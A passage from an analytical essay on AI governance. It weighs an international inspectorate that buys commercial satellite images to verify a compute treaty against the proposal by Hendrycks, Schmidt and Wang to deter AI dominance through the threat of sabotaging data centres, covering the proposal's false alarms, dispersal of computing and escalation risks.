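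Under the draft treaty, a challenge inspection would need the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China. As the text stands, either could block an inspection on its own territory. Other members could do little except embarrass the country that refused, and a public image of the disputed building would help them do so.

A middle course would be for the treaty to give an international inspectorate the right to buy any picture that a member's companies can take, even if those companies may not sell it to the public. Members without satellites could ask the inspectorate to look at a site, and could examine the pictures behind any accusation. An armed group could not buy pictures to see the damage from its last attack. The International Atomic Energy Agency already buys commercial pictures, but a government could in principle block those sales.

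At SkyWatch's starting rate, a monthly picture of 1,000 sites of 4 km² each would cost about $1.4 million a year, or roughly 1 per cent of what the nuclear agency spends on safeguards. Analysts would cost more. The political demands would be a bigger obstacle than the money, because governments would have to exempt the inspectorate from shutter control, even in wartime and even for pictures of their own forces. The inspectorate would also hold recent pictures of every important AI site in the world. Spies would try to get them, and a single leak could undo the benefit of keeping them from attackers.

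A formal right to satellite images might also fail when it mattered most, because a company is more likely to obey its own government than a treaty body. The inspectorate would therefore need suppliers in rival countries, so that no single government could cut off its images. Baker and colleagues add that an international verifier takes longer to set up than a national one and lacks the intelligence services of the large powers. It would be much better at watching declared sites than at working out where to look for hidden ones.

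Despite these drawbacks, an inspectorate with several image suppliers looks better for a treaty between rivals than images that one government can cut off or that only a few states have. The choice between such an inspectorate and open sale is closer, because open sale lets journalists and researchers check the inspectors as well as the states, and most of what it reveals about large data centres is already public.

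### Monitoring in order to attack

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed relying on deterrence instead of a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect that if a state seemed close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project out of fear. The rivals might begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, go as far as bombing data centres. If every state expected this, none would try to dominate the others through AI. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

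Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of sabotage already exists, because AI projects are fairly vulnerable to it, and that governments should make the threat more stable. For example, they say governments should state in advance which projects would provoke a response, and build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Remote sites would also be easier to watch, since a new campus in an empty landscape stands out even in free satellite images.

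Such deterrence depends on locating a rival's computing, as Teague and colleagues note. Under a treaty, governments would use a data centre's location to ask questions and perhaps inspect it, but under this proposal they would use it to threaten to destroy the building. A government that lets a rival monitor its sites therefore accepts that the rival could also target them. States that fear each other's progress more than an attack might tolerate this. For others, it is an extreme form of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, in which information that reassures one side also endangers the other.

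It would be hard to know when to act, because a satellite image can show that a rival has built a gigawatt of data centres but not whether the chips are training the model that other states fear. Finding that out would take spies or intercepted messages. False alarms would also do far more harm. About 200 of the 209 suspicious buildings in the calculation above were false alarms. An inspector who visits one of them loses a day, but a saboteur who acts on the same evidence attacks a harmless building, such as a cold store, in another country.

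Sabotage might also fail to stop the project. A state could spread its training over many small sites or keep copies of a finished model elsewhere, and research that needs only eight chips would survive the loss of any large data centre. Defenders of the proposal could reply that sabotage need only cause delay, and that the largest projects still depend on enormous campuses. This is a fair reply for now, but the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to move their computing to places that are harder to find and hit.

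The Gulf offers some evidence of this reaction. After Iran's attacks, the United Arab Emirates considered dividing its planned AI complex among several sites and putting some buildings underground. The comparison is limited, because the country was responding to a war rather than an announced policy of deterrence, and cloud data centres are not an attempt to dominate the world. Even so, a state that expects attacks has good reason to choose small or buried sites, which satellites are worst at finding. Repeated threats could therefore remove the visibility that deterrence depends on.

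The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. Nuclear deterrence has held partly because the act that triggers retaliation, a nuclear attack, is unmistakable. A training run has no such clear threshold, and two governments could disagree in good faith about whether one had crossed it. A state whose data centre was physically attacked might retaliate against more than data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that governments would start with covert cyberattacks and have time to talk before anything worse happened. That requires each side to recognise a limited attack as limited during a crisis, when both believe that losing the race could be fatal.

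Public pictures would do little to help the United States or China carry out such a policy, since both have reconnaissance satellites. They would matter more to everybody else. If one of them bombed a data centre and called it a dangerous AI project, other countries could use commercial pictures to check that the building existed, how large it was and how badly the attack had damaged it. They still couldn't check the accusation, because the evidence for it would have been inside the building.
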